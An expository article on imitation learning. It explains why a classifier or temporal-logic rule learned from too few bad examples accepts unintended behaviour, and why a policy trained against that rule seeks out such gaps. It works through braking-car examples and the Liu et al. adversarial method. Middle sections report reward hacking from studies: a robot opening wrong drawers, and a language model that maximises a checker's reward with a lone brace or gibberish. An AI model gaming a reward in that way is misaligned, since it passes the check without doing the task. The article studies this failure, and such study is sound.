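# Why a learned rule stays loose around expert behaviour when bad examples are missing

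## Learning a rule from good and bad examples

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods in which a system learns a task from records of it being done well. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, call the source of those records the expert, whether a person, an algorithm or several agents together. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, copies the expert's action in each situation. Other methods try to infer the expert's goal. One way to do that is to learn a rule that separates good behaviour from bad, and then train the system to satisfy it. But the rule has to be fitted to examples of bad behaviour as well as good, and nobody can collect examples of every kind of bad behaviour.

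Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with a car at an intersection. The car should stop when the light is red, and examples of a car running the light are easy to produce. But a car can also stop far before the intersection, or keep speeding up and braking as it approaches. Liu and colleagues think it impossible to record or design every such fault. One could add stopping across the line, creeping forward after a proper stop, or staying put after the light turns green.

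A recording of a careful driver who brakes smoothly and stops at the line for a red light is an expert demonstration. Labelled "correct", it becomes a positive example. A recording of a car driving through the red light, labelled "incorrect", is a negative example. A classifier is a function, fitted to labelled examples, that puts any new behaviour into one of these two classes. Here it is also the specification, the rule for which approaches to the light count as correct, including ones nobody has recorded. The approaches it classes as correct form its accepted set, and the edge of that set is the decision boundary.

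Suppose every negative example shows a car running the red light. The rule "the car stops somewhere before the intersection" then classifies every example correctly. But it also accepts a car that stops forty metres back, which is a false positive, meaning bad behaviour that the classifier accepts. This boundary is loose because it includes behaviour far from anything the careful driver does. A tight boundary stays close to the positive examples and would exclude the early stop, but it might also exclude a good driver who brakes a little later than the ones on record. The same boundary can be tight in one respect and loose in another. This one strictly requires the car to stop but allows it to stop anywhere before the intersection.

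### A small formula for a braking car

Liu and colleagues write their specifications in Signal Temporal Logic (STL), a formal language for statements about how measured quantities behave over time. The basic unit is a predicate, a comparison such as "speed is below 12 metres per second". An "always" operator, written □, requires the predicate to hold at every moment of a time window. An "eventually" operator, ◇, requires it to hold at one moment at least. For a car approaching a red light, with speed $v$ in metres per second and time in seconds, one could write

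$$\varphi = \Box_{[0,5]}(v < 12)\ \wedge\ \Diamond_{[3,5]}(v < 1)$$

The car stays below 12 m/s for the whole five seconds and is practically stationary at some point between the third and the fifth second.

Robustness is a number that measures how strongly a trace satisfies or violates the formula. *A Smooth Robustness Measure of Signal Temporal Logic for Symbolic Control* (Gilpin, Kurtz and Lin, 2020) gives the standard rules for computing it. A predicate contributes the distance between the measured value and the threshold. "Always" takes the smallest such value in the window, "eventually" takes the largest, and "and" takes the smaller of its two parts. The trace satisfies the formula if the result is positive and violates it if the result is negative, so the decision boundary lies where robustness is zero.

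Suppose the stop line is 30 metres ahead and the car holds each speed for one second. The careful driver's speeds are 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0 m/s. The "always" part compares each speed with 12, and the smallest margin is at the start, where 12 − 10 = 2. The "eventually" part takes the largest value from seconds three to five, where 1 − 4 = −3, 1 − 2 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1, so its value is 1. The robustness of the whole trace is the smaller of 2 and 1, which is 1. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2020) describes this number as roughly the distance by which a signal can change before the verdict flips. This matches the example, where the trace fails if the final speed rises by more than 1 m/s.

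| Approach to the light | Speed at seconds 0 to 5 | "Always" part | "Eventually" part | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth stop at the line | 10, 8, 6, 4, 2, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Runs the light | 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 2 | −9 | −9 |
| Stops 16 metres short | 10, 4, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Speeds up and brakes repeatedly | 10, 5, 9, 2, 4, 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The formula detects the car that runs the light by a wide margin, but it gives the other two faults exactly the same score as careful driving.

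Adding the requirement that the car keep moving faster than 1 m/s up to the fourth second lowers the early stop's score to −1. The amended rule is still too loose, because the jerky approach keeps its score of 1. It is also too tight, because it excludes a driver whose speeds are 10, 9, 7, 4, 0, 0 m/s, who makes a decent stop exactly at the line, one second sooner than the first driver.

### Sorting records and training a policy

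A loose boundary can be harmless if the classifier is only used to pick out the cars that ran the light in camera footage, because a fault that no driver in the footage commits can't lead to a wrong label. Liu and colleagues fit their formula by lowering its misclassification rate, the share of labelled traces it classifies wrongly. On footage that contains only smooth stops and red-light runners, the first formula above has a misclassification rate of zero.

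When the formula becomes a training target, it is used to train a policy, which is the rule by which a system chooses its actions (in this case, how hard to brake or accelerate at each moment). Liu and colleagues adjust the policy to maximise the average robustness of the traces that the policy itself produces, so the footage no longer determines which approaches come up. No trace can score above 1 under the formula, since a speed cannot be negative, and the smooth stop, the early stop, the jerky stop and a car that never moves off all reach that maximum. Training therefore does not favour the careful driver, and which of these behaviours the policy ends up with depends on where it started and on what is easiest to learn.

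Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, argue that a robot policy trained with a success classifier can reach situations unlike any in the classifier's data, where the classifier may wrongly report success. The extent of this problem depends strongly on the negative examples, and they think only negatives covering every possible situation would prevent it. They also argue that false positives cause the harm, because training pushes the policy towards whatever scores well, including behaviour the classifier wrongly accepts. It does not push the policy towards good behaviour that the classifier wrongly rejects.

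A robot experiment measured the difference between using a reward model, a learned function that scores behaviour, to sort attempts and using it for training. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle one of several drawers. One version of the training maximised the score from a reward model called Robometer. Robometer sorted attempts well, scoring a random success from the untrained policy above a random failure about 85% of the time (an AUROC of .850). Training against it raised the rate at which the robot opened the right drawer by 10.2 percentage points, but also raised the rate at which it opened a wrong drawer and failed the task by 10.9 points. Training on the simulator's own record of whether the task was done raised success by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged.

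The good sorting figure hid the problem because it is an average over two very different groups of failures. Luo and colleagues split it as

$$A = \lambda A_{\text{wrong}} + (1-\lambda) A_{\text{other}}$$

where $A_{\text{wrong}}$ is the AUROC of successes against wrong-drawer failures, $A_{\text{other}}$ the AUROC against all remaining failures, and $\lambda$ the share of failures that involve the wrong drawer. Before training, $\lambda$ was about 0.17. Robometer barely separated successes from wrong-drawer failures (.539, where .5 is guessing), but most of the other failures were attempts that got nowhere, and for those the AUROC works out at about .91. The easy negatives carried the average.

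They also explain why training brings out the hard ones. Suppose the training maximises the score minus a penalty, of strength $\beta$, for departing from the initial policy $\pi_0$. The best policy then reweights each attempt $\tau$ by its score $r(\tau)$:

$$\pi_\beta(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

When training changes the policy only slightly (large $\beta$), an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score exceeds the average over all the policy's current attempts. Wrong-drawer failures averaged .61, successes .64, and all attempts together .32, so wrong-drawer failures became more common even though Robometer scored them slightly below successes. Early in training, the average attempt scores low, so a false positive can easily spread without outscoring the correct behaviour.

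Training a classifier to separate good examples from bad more accurately does not reliably fix this. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model to check answers to mathematics problems. On a fixed test set, the share of correct answers it accepted rose from 0.49 to 0.62, and the share of accepted answers that were correct rose from 0.68 to 0.73. They then used it, after a rule-based checker, to train another model. After about 450 rounds, the reward rose sharply, but the score from GPT-4o, the reference judge, did not. The model being trained had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish. With a different checker in the same study, which gives a verdict without first writing out its reasoning, the reward stayed within 0.004 of the reference throughout. A classifier can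 therefore remain reliable when another model is trained against it, but its accuracy on fixed data is a poor guide to whether it will.

A checker's error rate before training is also a poor guide to how well training will go. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models to do sums with decimals, using a deliberately loose checker that also accepted answers close to the right one. By around step 50, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer the models gave. Since almost every answer then earned full reward, the models had little to learn from, and progress stalled below the level reached with an exact checker. The researchers then halved the band of tolerated answers by allowing errors on only one side of the correct answer. This checker accepted a strictly smaller set of answers and had a lower initial error rate, but the results were worse,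 especially for the larger of the two models. Egashira and colleagues suggest that a one-sided band pushes the model steadily towards over- or underestimating. Because they wrote the errors into the checker by hand, the experiment shows how a given gap affects training, but not how often learned classifiers have gaps of that shape. It does show that a tighter boundary isn't always better, because the position of the slack matters as well as its size.

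Looseness in a learned rule does no harm where the policy cannot exploit it. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of automatic checkers for language models, calls a false positive exploitable when the policy can produce the triggering behaviour often enough for training to reinforce it. A policy cannot learn to exploit errors that occur at random. In one experiment the review describes, a model trained with the rewards for 40% of the questions reversed still reached 72% on a mathematics test, against 76% with clean rewards, though another model collapsed with 30% reversed. Gupta and Joshi also point out that nearly all published error rates come from fixed sets of outputs, while a policy's outputs keep changing during training. For the car, a gap in the rule for approaches at 200 km/h is harmless if the engine cannot manage that speed, but a gap for early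 stops matters because the car can easily brake early.

### Where bad examples come from

The negative examples largely determine where the gaps are, so it matters how engineers get them. The obvious way is to record them, for instance with a camera that films cars running red lights at an intersection. But recordings capture only the faults that drivers actually commit, and a half-trained policy commits others. Engineers can also design negatives by hand, though these cover only the faults that somebody thought of. Liu and colleagues did this in a driving simulator, with cars that fail to slow for a pedestrian and cars that stop when no pedestrian is there.

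An algorithm can take over the work of producing negative examples, which we can call generated negatives. One method lets the policy drive, labels every one of its approaches incorrect, refits the classifier and trains the policy again. A classifier that learns to tell the expert's behaviour from the policy's is called a discriminator, a term from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces imitations and another learns to detect them. The system of Liu and colleagues works this way, with an STL formula as the discriminator. Once the policy starts to drive well, some of its approaches are acceptable, but the method still labels them incorrect, which adds mislabelled negatives to the data.

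Another way to get bad examples is to alter good ones slightly. Moving the stopping point in the careful driver's trace back ten metres produces a near-miss negative, a bad example that differs only a little from correct behaviour. Whoever makes the change has to know that it makes the behaviour bad, since a shift of only ten centimetres would not.

Negative examples can also be inferred from what the expert chooses not to do. Suppose a careful driver waits forty seconds at a red light when driving on would be quicker. If we assume the driver wants to arrive soon, something must be wrong with driving on, so it can serve as a negative example even though nobody did it. The inference is unreliable if the assumption about what the driver wants is wrong.

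One can also ask a human teacher to label behaviours. People cannot label everything, so it matters which behaviours they are asked about. Singh and colleagues had their robot ask for 25 to 75 labels in a training run. Each time, it showed the user the unlabelled situation that the classifier rated most likely to be a success, because false positives can only be found among the situations the classifier accepts.

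## Why missing bad examples leave the boundary loose

Negative examples, whatever their source, affect a learned rule only because training penalises the rule for accepting them. Behaviour that appears in no example adds nothing to the training error, whether the rule accepts or rejects it. This is how the rule "the car stops somewhere before the intersection" could fit the red-light examples perfectly. Any other boundary that separates the good examples from the bad ones also has zero error, so the error cannot be used to choose between them.

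In *On the Complexity of Teaching*, Goldman and Kearns (1992) treat learning as elimination. Every rule the learner can express starts as a candidate, and each labelled example eliminates the candidates that classify it wrongly. The learner can be sure of the right rule only when all the others have been eliminated. Goldman and Kearns prove that choosing the fewest examples for this is equivalent to the minimum cover problem, which is to cover a list of objects with as few sets as possible. Here the objects are the wrong rules, and each example is the set of wrong rules it eliminates. The hundredth recording of a car running the light therefore adds very little, because the first ninety-nine have already eliminated nearly every rule it could. One recording of a car that stops far too early would eliminate more of the remaining candidates.

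### How training picks one boundary

When several rules have the same error, a learning algorithm needs another criterion to choose one. Liu and colleagues, for example, use a training loss that also rewards a wide margin and penalises complicated formulas.

The margin is the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. It is widest when the boundary lies midway between the nearest good example and the nearest bad one. *The Teaching Dimension of Kernel Perceptron* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the effect with a rule that is a threshold on a line. A learner that accepts any threshold consistent with its examples can never find the right one from finitely many of them, because a gap always remains between the nearest good and bad examples. A support vector machine, a standard classifier that chooses the boundary with the widest margin, needs only two examples, one on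 each side of the right threshold and equally far from it, even if that distance is large.

But somebody has to know the right threshold to place the examples like that. If the nearest good example lies a distance $a$ inside the right boundary and the nearest bad example lies a distance $b$ outside it, the midway rule puts the boundary $(b-a)/2$ too far out. For example, if the good examples reach the edge of what is acceptable and the nearest bad example is 60 metres beyond it, the boundary ends up 30 metres too far out.

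The preference for simple rules loosens the boundary in a different way, by dropping whole conditions. A proof by Goldman and Kearns shows how. Suppose a rule requires $r$ separate yes-or-no conditions to hold together, but there are only $r-1$ negative examples. For each negative, a learner can pick one condition that the example violates, then combine the picked conditions into a new rule that rejects every negative. The new rule also accepts every positive, because all its conditions come from the true rule. Yet it has at most $r-1$ conditions, so it omits at least one real requirement, and the learner cannot detect this from the data. A learner that prefers short rules will choose a rule of this kind over the true one.

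To show that a condition matters, a negative example must therefore violate that condition and no other. A car that runs the light while speeding and swerving breaks three rules, so a classifier can reject it after learning only one of them. Liu and colleagues observed this problem with a simulated robot whose expert always steered round an obstacle. The formula they learned omits the obstacle because its other conditions were enough to classify the data.

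A learner needs this preference for short rules. If every careful driver on record happened to drive a blue car, a learner without it could require blue cars, and would then reject good drivers in red ones.

### Why optimisation seeks out false positives

Training a policy against the rule pushes it toward the behaviour with the highest score. In methods that use a margin or robustness as the score, this grows with distance from the boundary. The boundary lies close to some of the examples, because the nearest ones on either side determined its position. So a policy that moves away from the boundary on the accepted side moves past the good examples into regions that no example covers.

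Those regions are usually large. If the rule accepts a range twice as wide as the expert's in every measured quantity, the expert's behaviour fills a quarter of the accepted set when there are two quantities, and less than a thousandth when there are ten. With ten quantities, a policy that chose at random among accepted behaviours would almost always choose something the expert never does.

Errors in the learned rule also matter much more when a policy maximises the score than when the rule only sorts behaviours. If a classifier wrongly accepts one bad behaviour in a thousand, and the bad behaviours turn up at random, it makes a mistake with 0.1% of them. But a policy that tries all thousand and keeps whichever scores best can end up producing the one that the classifier wrongly accepts every time.

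### A car and a stop line

In an invented example, an expert driver always stops between 1 and 3 metres before a line. The only bad example is a car that stopped 5 metres past the line. A car can stop anywhere from 40 metres before the line to 10 metres past it. The learned rule is as simple as the examples permit. It puts each limit midway between the nearest good and bad stops, and it scores a stop by its distance to the nearest limit.

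The overrun is 5 metres past the line and the nearest good stop is 1 metre before it, so the rule's boundary falls at the midpoint, 2 metres past the line. There is no bad example of a car stopping too early, so the rule has no limit on that side and accepts every stop short of the boundary. The score keeps rising as the car stops earlier, so the policy stops 40 metres before the line, the earliest point the road allows.

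Now label that stop negative and refit the rule. It gains an upper limit midway between 3 and 40 metres, at 21.5. The best score is now in the middle of the accepted range, at 9.75 metres, and the policy moves there. The process repeats:

| Negative examples so far | The rule accepts stops from | The policy stops at |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m past the line | 2 m past the line to any distance before it | 40 m before |
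| the above, and 40 m before | 2 m past to 21.5 m before | 9.75 m before |
| the above, and 9.75 m before | 2 m past to 6.375 m before | 2.19 m before |

The loop ends with a policy that stops at 2.19 metres, which is within the expert's range. Labelling this stop negative would put a bad example between two good ones, and no pair of limits could then classify all of them correctly.

The rule still accepts a car that overruns the line by 1.9 metres. Generated negatives tighten the boundary only where the policy goes, and the policy never stopped past the line, so the limit on that side has not moved since the beginning.

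The loop tightens the upper limit quickly. If the road allowed a stop 400 metres before the line, the policy would stop at 400, 99.75, 24.69, 5.92 and then 1.23 metres, so a road ten times as long adds only two rounds. One well-placed near miss tightens the lower limit, which the loop cannot do. Replacing the 5-metre overrun with an overrun of half a metre moves that limit to 0.25 metres before the line. After one more round than in the table, the loop then ends with a rule that accepts stops from 0.25 to 3.30 metres before the line, close to what the expert does.

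The example assumes that the car stops exactly where the policy aims. A real policy's stops vary, especially early in training, and some might overrun the line and supply the missing bad example. This helps only with faults within the range of variation, which usually narrows as the policy improves.

### How many bad examples a rule needs

In the stop-line example, a tight rule needed a near miss on each side. Measuring more quantities adds more sides. A box-shaped rule sets a lower and an upper limit for every measured quantity, and accepts a behaviour if each is within its limits. With one quantity, the box is an interval with two ends. With two, it is a rectangle with four sides, and with $d$ quantities it has $2d$ faces.

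Goldman and Kearns calculate how many examples are needed to identify the box when each quantity can take only whole-number values, so that the possible behaviours form a grid. In the worst case, $d$ quantities require two positives and $2d$ negatives. The positives are two opposite corners of the box, which show that it is at least that large. Each negative lies one step outside the box in one quantity and within the limits in all the others. All $2d$ negatives are needed because, for every face, there is a larger box that extends one step further through that face and is otherwise the same. The extra layers of these larger boxes don't overlap, so a single negative can eliminate only one of them. If the quantities are the stopping position and the hardest braking, the four negatives are a car that stops slightly too late, one that stops slightly too early, one that brakes slightly too hard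 and one that brakes slightly too gently.

In their driving simulation, Liu and colleagues recorded the position and speed of each of two cars at 58 time steps. A box over all these values would have 4 × 58 = 232 dimensions and need 464 near-miss negatives. Their data set contained nearly that many negatives, 400, but these showed only two kinds of fault.

The figure of 464 also assumes that someone who already knows the right box picks the negatives. If faults instead turned up at random, each a near miss on one face and every face equally likely, seeing all 464 would take about 3,100 recordings on average. Real faults are rarely near misses, and some are much more common than others, so even 3,100 is probably too low.

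Two other things reduce the number. A car can't change its speed arbitrarily from one moment to the next, so a policy can't reach many of the gaps. A formula in Signal Temporal Logic also doesn't set separate limits for each moment. The two-part formula for the braking car has two speed thresholds and four window ends, so only six numbers need to be determined. However, such a formula can express far fewer rules.

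When limits can lie anywhere, not just on a grid, near misses leave some slack. Gao, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2017), in *Preference-based Teaching of Unions of Geometric Objects*, point out that no finite set of examples then identifies a rectangle exactly, unless the learner has its own preference, such as for the smallest rectangle that fits. If the good examples reach the true limits, the midway rule places each face too far out by half the distance to its near miss, so closer near misses leave less slack.

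Each face of a box can only move in or out, so one near miss per face is enough. A more flexible boundary can also tilt, bend or bulge in places, and the examples have to rule out each of these. Kumar and colleagues count the examples that a teacher needs for a perceptron, a classifier that adds up weighted quantities and checks the sign of the sum. A perceptron's boundary is flat, but a kernel version can have a curved one. With a polynomial kernel of degree $k$, which works with products of $k$ quantities, the teacher needs $\binom{d+k-1}{k}$ examples, up to a constant factor, given a mild condition on the target rule. This count includes both good and bad examples.

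| Shape of the boundary | Examples needed in $d$ dimensions | For $d = 232$ |
|---|---|---|
| Box on a grid | $2d$ negatives, 2 positives | 464 and 2 |
| Flat | on the order of $d$ | 232 |
| Curved, degree 2 | on the order of $d(d+1)/2$ | 27,028 |
| Curved, degree 3 | on the order of $d(d+1)(d+2)/6$ | 2,108,184 |
| Gaussian kernel | no finite number | none |

A flat boundary needs fewer examples than a box because it has only one face. The Gaussian kernel, at the other end of the table, allows a boundary to bend almost anywhere, and a finite set of examples can determine that boundary only approximately. Kumar and colleagues measure how good the approximation is by the average loss over the data distribution. This average can be small even if the loss is large in regions where data are rare, and a policy may well enter those regions.

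Goldman and Kearns show that a teacher can teach a formula containing "or" with at most one example for each condition and one for each alternative, if the conditions are simple yes-or-no ones and the learner knows how many alternatives there are. If the learner doesn't know the number, the teacher can't stop it from adding another alternative, which could accept something that none of the examples excludes.

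In the extreme case, a learner considers only the rule "accept nothing" and, for each possible behaviour, a rule that accepts that behaviour alone. To convince this learner that nothing is acceptable, a teacher has to present every behaviour as a negative example, because any behaviour left out could still be a false positive. Yet the learner needs only a handful of random examples to sort behaviours well on average. The usual measure of how many such examples a learner needs for a low average error, the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, is one for these rules, which is about as low as it can be.

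### The best possible discriminator

Some of this looseness comes from having few examples or from the shapes a rule can take. It is worth asking what would remain without these limits, and for a discriminator one can work out the answer. A discriminator usually gives the probability $D(x)$ that a behaviour $x$ came from the expert. Let $p_E(x)$ be the density of expert behaviour at $x$, meaning how common it is there, and $p_N(x)$ the density of the negative examples. With equally many examples of each, the training maximises

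$$\int \big[\,p_E(x)\log D(x) + p_N(x)\log(1-D(x))\,\big]\,dx$$

An exercise in the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on generative adversarial networks asks the reader to imagine that $D$ can take any value at each $x$, regardless of its values elsewhere. In that case one can maximise the bracket separately at every point. *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) does this by setting the derivative with respect to $D$ to zero:

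$$\frac{p_E(x)}{D(x)} - \frac{p_N(x)}{1-D(x)} = 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad D^*(x) = \frac{p_E(x)}{p_E(x)+p_N(x)}$$

Rearranging gives $D^*/(1-D^*) = p_E/p_N$. The best discriminator therefore measures the ratio of the two densities, and its decision boundary, $D^* = 1/2$, is where the densities are equal.

A high score means that a behaviour is more common among the expert's examples than among the negatives, not that the expert often behaves that way. Suppose 60% of an expert's stops are right at the line and 0.1% are ten metres early, while the figures for the negatives are 2% and 0.001%. The ratio is 30 for a stop at the line and 100 for the early stop, so a policy that maximises the ratio will choose the early stop. More data from the same sources wouldn't change this, but a different set of negatives would. If the policy's own early stops make up half of the negatives, the ratio for an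 early stop falls to about 0.002, and the ratio for a stop at the line rises to 60.

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove the corresponding result for a discriminator that compares pairs of answers from an expert language model and a learner trained to imitate it. The best score is the logarithm of the density ratio, up to a constant for each question. In their example there are two kinds of answer. The expert gives the better kind 80% of the time and the learner 20%, so the better kind scores higher by log 16, or 2.77. If half of the negatives come instead from earlier versions of the learner, which gave each kind equally often, the difference shrinks to 2.01, so the reward changes even though the expert and the answers stay the same.

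Their proof requires both models to give every possible answer some probability, because the ratio breaks down otherwise. Where the expert has some density and the negatives have none, the best discriminator returns 1, so anything the expert did there gets the top score, however rarely it happened. Where neither has any density, both terms in the bracket are zero and $D$ can take any value. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), which introduced the adversarial method, accordingly says that the discriminator doesn't need to be defined there. A real network or formula still returns some value, which depends on how it extrapolates. In the stop-line example, neither the expert nor the negatives had any density from 3 to 40 metres before the line, and the policy went straight to that region.

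A region that once had bad examples can also lose them. Ma and colleagues warn that when all the negative examples come from the latest version of the policy, the discriminator stops training on any kind of failure that version happens not to produce, even if the policy could still return to it.

Negatives can have some density everywhere and still be too far from the expert's behaviour to help much. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, call this the density-chasm problem. When the two kinds of example are very different, a classifier can separate them almost perfectly and still estimate the density ratio poorly. They saw this happen once the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(p_E/p_N)$ over the expert's behaviour, exceeded about 20, which corresponds to a typical ratio of roughly 500 million. With many measured quantities, the divergence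 can easily reach the hundreds.

To find the cause, Rhodes and colleagues trained a classifier to tell samples of a very narrow bell curve from samples of a broad one. The classifier had a single adjustable number, which could be set to give exactly the right answer, and the researchers could search for the best fit directly. Even with 10,000 samples of each kind, the fitted value was far from the right one. Since neither the model nor the search was at fault, the only remaining explanation is chance variation in a finite sample. More data barely helps, because the number of samples had to grow exponentially for the error to fall linearly.

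Their remedy is a chain of intermediate data sets, made by blending samples of the two kinds in different proportions. A classifier compares each set with its neighbours, and the product of the estimated ratios gives the overall ratio. In the bell-curve test, 100 samples with a chain gave a better result than 100,000 without one. Like near-miss negatives, the blended samples make the classification hard, but nobody has to label them good or bad. For certain families of distributions, *Estimating the Density Ratio between Distributions with High Discrepancy* (2023) describes another remedy that changes the loss function and the way of minimising it.

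How close the negatives were to the real data also mattered in a test with images of handwritten digits. Rhodes and colleagues used artificial images as negatives and turned the learned ratio into a model of what digits look like, scored in bits per dimension, where lower is better. Simple random noise scored 2.01 as a model of digits. A single classifier trained against that noise learned almost nothing, scoring between 1.96 and 2.01 depending on how they estimated it. A chain of classifiers scored between 1.35 and 1.39. When the negatives came from a neural network that already imitated digits well, a single classifier did about as well as a chain, at 1.09 to 1.10. These results suggest that hard negatives are worth more than many easy ones, but they measure only how well a classifier models data, and no policy was trained against it.

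Negative examples can also be too similar to the expert's. Once the policy behaves exactly as the expert does, its examples have the same density as the expert's everywhere, and $D^*$ is one half for every behaviour that either of them shows. This is the ideal outcome for the policy, and *Generative Adversarial Networks* proves that the training has its only optimum there. But a discriminator that returns one half for everything no longer contains a boundary. An engineer who also wants the rule, perhaps to train a different car, has to take it from an earlier round, with whatever gaps it still had.

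## A simulated car and robot whose own failures become bad examples

Liu and colleagues use a Signal Temporal Logic formula as the discriminator. The formula either accepts or rejects a trace, so it can't end up outputting one half for every trace. They want one training run to produce both a policy that behaves like the expert and a formula that a person can read, correct and apply elsewhere. Ho and Ermon combined adversarial training with imitation learning in 2016, but their approach makes it hard to tell what task the policy has learned. As far as Liu and colleagues know, they were the first to use adversarial training to learn a temporal-logic formula and a policy together.

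### A network that can be read as a formula

*Learning Signal Temporal Logic through Neural Network for Interpretable Classification* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2022) introduced the inference network that produces the formula. The network's parameters determine the formula's predicates, thresholds and time windows, and how "and" and "or" connect the predicates, so nobody has to supply a template in advance.

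For each trace, the network returns an approximate robustness. The exact value is hard to train on because "always" depends only on the worst moment in its window, so a small change at any other moment has no effect. The approximation is smooth, which allows training by gradients, and it always has the same sign as the exact value. The network and the printed formula therefore accept the same traces, though their scores can differ.

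To fit the formula to $N$ labelled traces, Liu and colleagues minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\bigl(0,\ \epsilon - l_i\, r_i\bigr)\;+\;\beta_1\,\mathrm{Reg}\;-\;\beta_2\,\epsilon$$

where $r_i$ is the robustness of trace $i$ and $l_i$ is its label, +1 for an expert demonstration and −1 for a negative example. The sum is a hinge loss. A trace adds nothing to it if it lies on the right side of the boundary by at least the margin $\epsilon$, and otherwise adds the shortfall. Reg grows with the complexity of the formula, and the last term rewards a wide margin.

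Under the two-part formula for the braking car, the smooth stop has a robustness of 1 and the red-light runner has −9. With a margin of 0.5, neither adds to this loss, because both are on the right side by more than 0.5. If the policy then stops 16 metres short, that trace also has a robustness of 1. Once it enters the data as a negative, it adds 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 to the loss, which training can remove only by changing the formula.

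The weights $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ determine how many misfits training allows. A slightly wider margin raises the hinge loss in proportion to the share of traces that are inside the margin or on the wrong side, and lowers the last term in proportion to $\beta_2$. At the best margin the two effects cancel, so that share is about $\beta_2$. With $\beta_2 = 0.05$, roughly one trace in twenty may be too close to the boundary or misclassified. The complexity penalty can exclude conditions that are rarely needed. If only 1% of traces need a condition, and each adds a loss of 1 without it, including the condition lowers the average loss by 0.01. Training will leave it out if it raises the complexity term by more than that.

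Li and colleagues trained their network with Adam, a standard gradient method. Liu and colleagues found that Adam tended to get stuck in poor solutions, so they used dual annealing, which combines a broad search over all parameters with local gradient steps. Dual annealing needs a lot of computation when the network is large. After the search, they simplified the formula.

### Driving through recorded traffic

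The policy is a recurrent neural network, so its actions depend on all earlier states as well as the current one. Many formulas require this. For example, when a robot that has to shuttle between two places is halfway, the correct direction depends on which place it just left.

Liu and colleagues assume that the equations of motion of the car or robot are known and differentiable. They can then calculate how a small change in the policy's parameters alters the controls, which alter the trace and, in turn, its robustness. While the formula stays fixed, they adjust the parameters in the direction that raises the average robustness, using a new sample of starting states for each adjustment.

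In the driving study, the simulated car drives alongside another car whose movements are replayed from one of the recorded traces. This makes negatives easy to generate, since the policy never has to interact with live traffic. Each generated negative also has the same surroundings as some recorded trace, so the formula can't reject it based on the other car's behaviour. But the other car never reacts to the learner and only does what is in the recordings.

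### The loop and its stopping rule

The full algorithm alternates between the two networks:

1. Fit the formula to the labelled traces.
2. Train the policy to maximise the average robustness under that formula.
3. Run the policy from new starting states, label every resulting trace negative, and add these traces to the data.
4. Fit the formula again. Stop if it can no longer classify every trace correctly, and otherwise return to step 2.

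If the data contain only expert demonstrations, a policy with random parameters produces the first batch of negatives. These are easy to reject because a robot steering at random rarely makes progress, but later negatives become harder to reject as the policy improves. Every earlier batch stays in the data, so the formula is still tested on old failures. Ma and colleagues found that this protection is missing when all negatives come from the latest policy.

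Liu and colleagues interpret the stopping condition as a sign that the formula can no longer separate the policy's behaviour from the expert's. The stop-line calculation ended in the same way, with a policy inside the expert's range. But the misclassification rate can stay above zero for other reasons. A single generated trace that lies among the demonstrations is enough to keep it there, even if all the others are still bad. The search may also have missed a formula that would have worked, or the complexity penalty may have outweighed the benefit of a condition that was needed to classify only a few traces. Conversely, a network with room for many conditions could keep finding accidental differences between the policy and the expert, and the mislabelled negatives would then make the formula too tight.

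The 2024 paper gives no misclassification rate for either of its final formulas. It also leaves open whether each is the last formula that separated the data or the first that failed to separate it.

### A robot that learns from good examples only

The first study has 300 positive traces of 20 time steps each and no recorded negatives. A simulated wheeled robot starts somewhere in a small square, visits region A or region B, and then goes to region C, always avoiding an obstacle on the way. The inference network receives the robot's distances to the centres of A, B, C and the obstacle rather than its coordinates, so a person has already chosen which four places might matter.

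After four rounds, Liu and colleagues obtained the formula

$$\bigl(\Diamond_{[2,14]}\, d_A < 1.5 \ \vee\ \Diamond_{[4,12]}\, d_B < 0.86\bigr)\ \wedge\ \Diamond_{[12,20]}\, d_C < 0.69$$

where $d_A$, $d_B$ and $d_C$ are the distances to the three regions' centres and ∨ means "or". In words, the robot must come within 1.5 units of the centre of A at some step from 2 to 14, or within 0.86 of the centre of B at some step from 4 to 12. It must also come within 0.69 of the centre of C at some step from 12 to 20. Liu and colleagues report that the final policy performs the task. Getting this close to the expert's task without a single recorded failure is the best result in the paper.

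Suppose a robot passes 0.2 from the centre of B at step 8 and 0.1 from the centre of C at step 16. The B part of the formula is 0.86 − 0.2 = 0.66, the C part is 0.69 − 0.1 = 0.59, and the robustness is the smaller of the two, 0.59. The robot's position between steps 8 and 16 doesn't enter the calculation, so a route through the obstacle gets the same robustness as a route around it.

The formula would have needed a condition about the obstacle only if the loop had produced a robot that reached the right regions on time but hit the obstacle. Robots steering at random usually miss the regions, and the trained policies may have happened to take a clear route.

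The formula also doesn't fully enforce the order of the visits. The expert always goes to C last, but the formula's window for A stays open until step 14, while the window for C opens at step 12. A robot that can get from C to A in two steps could therefore visit C at step 12 and A at step 14 and still satisfy the formula. The formula does rule out visiting B after C, because B's window closes at the step when C's opens.

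The accepted circle around A has three times the area of the one around B. This could be another effect of the loop, because the final policy always goes to B and the generated negatives may have tightened only that circle. But the paper doesn't give the true sizes of the regions, so the one around A may simply be larger.

### Why the policy uses only one region

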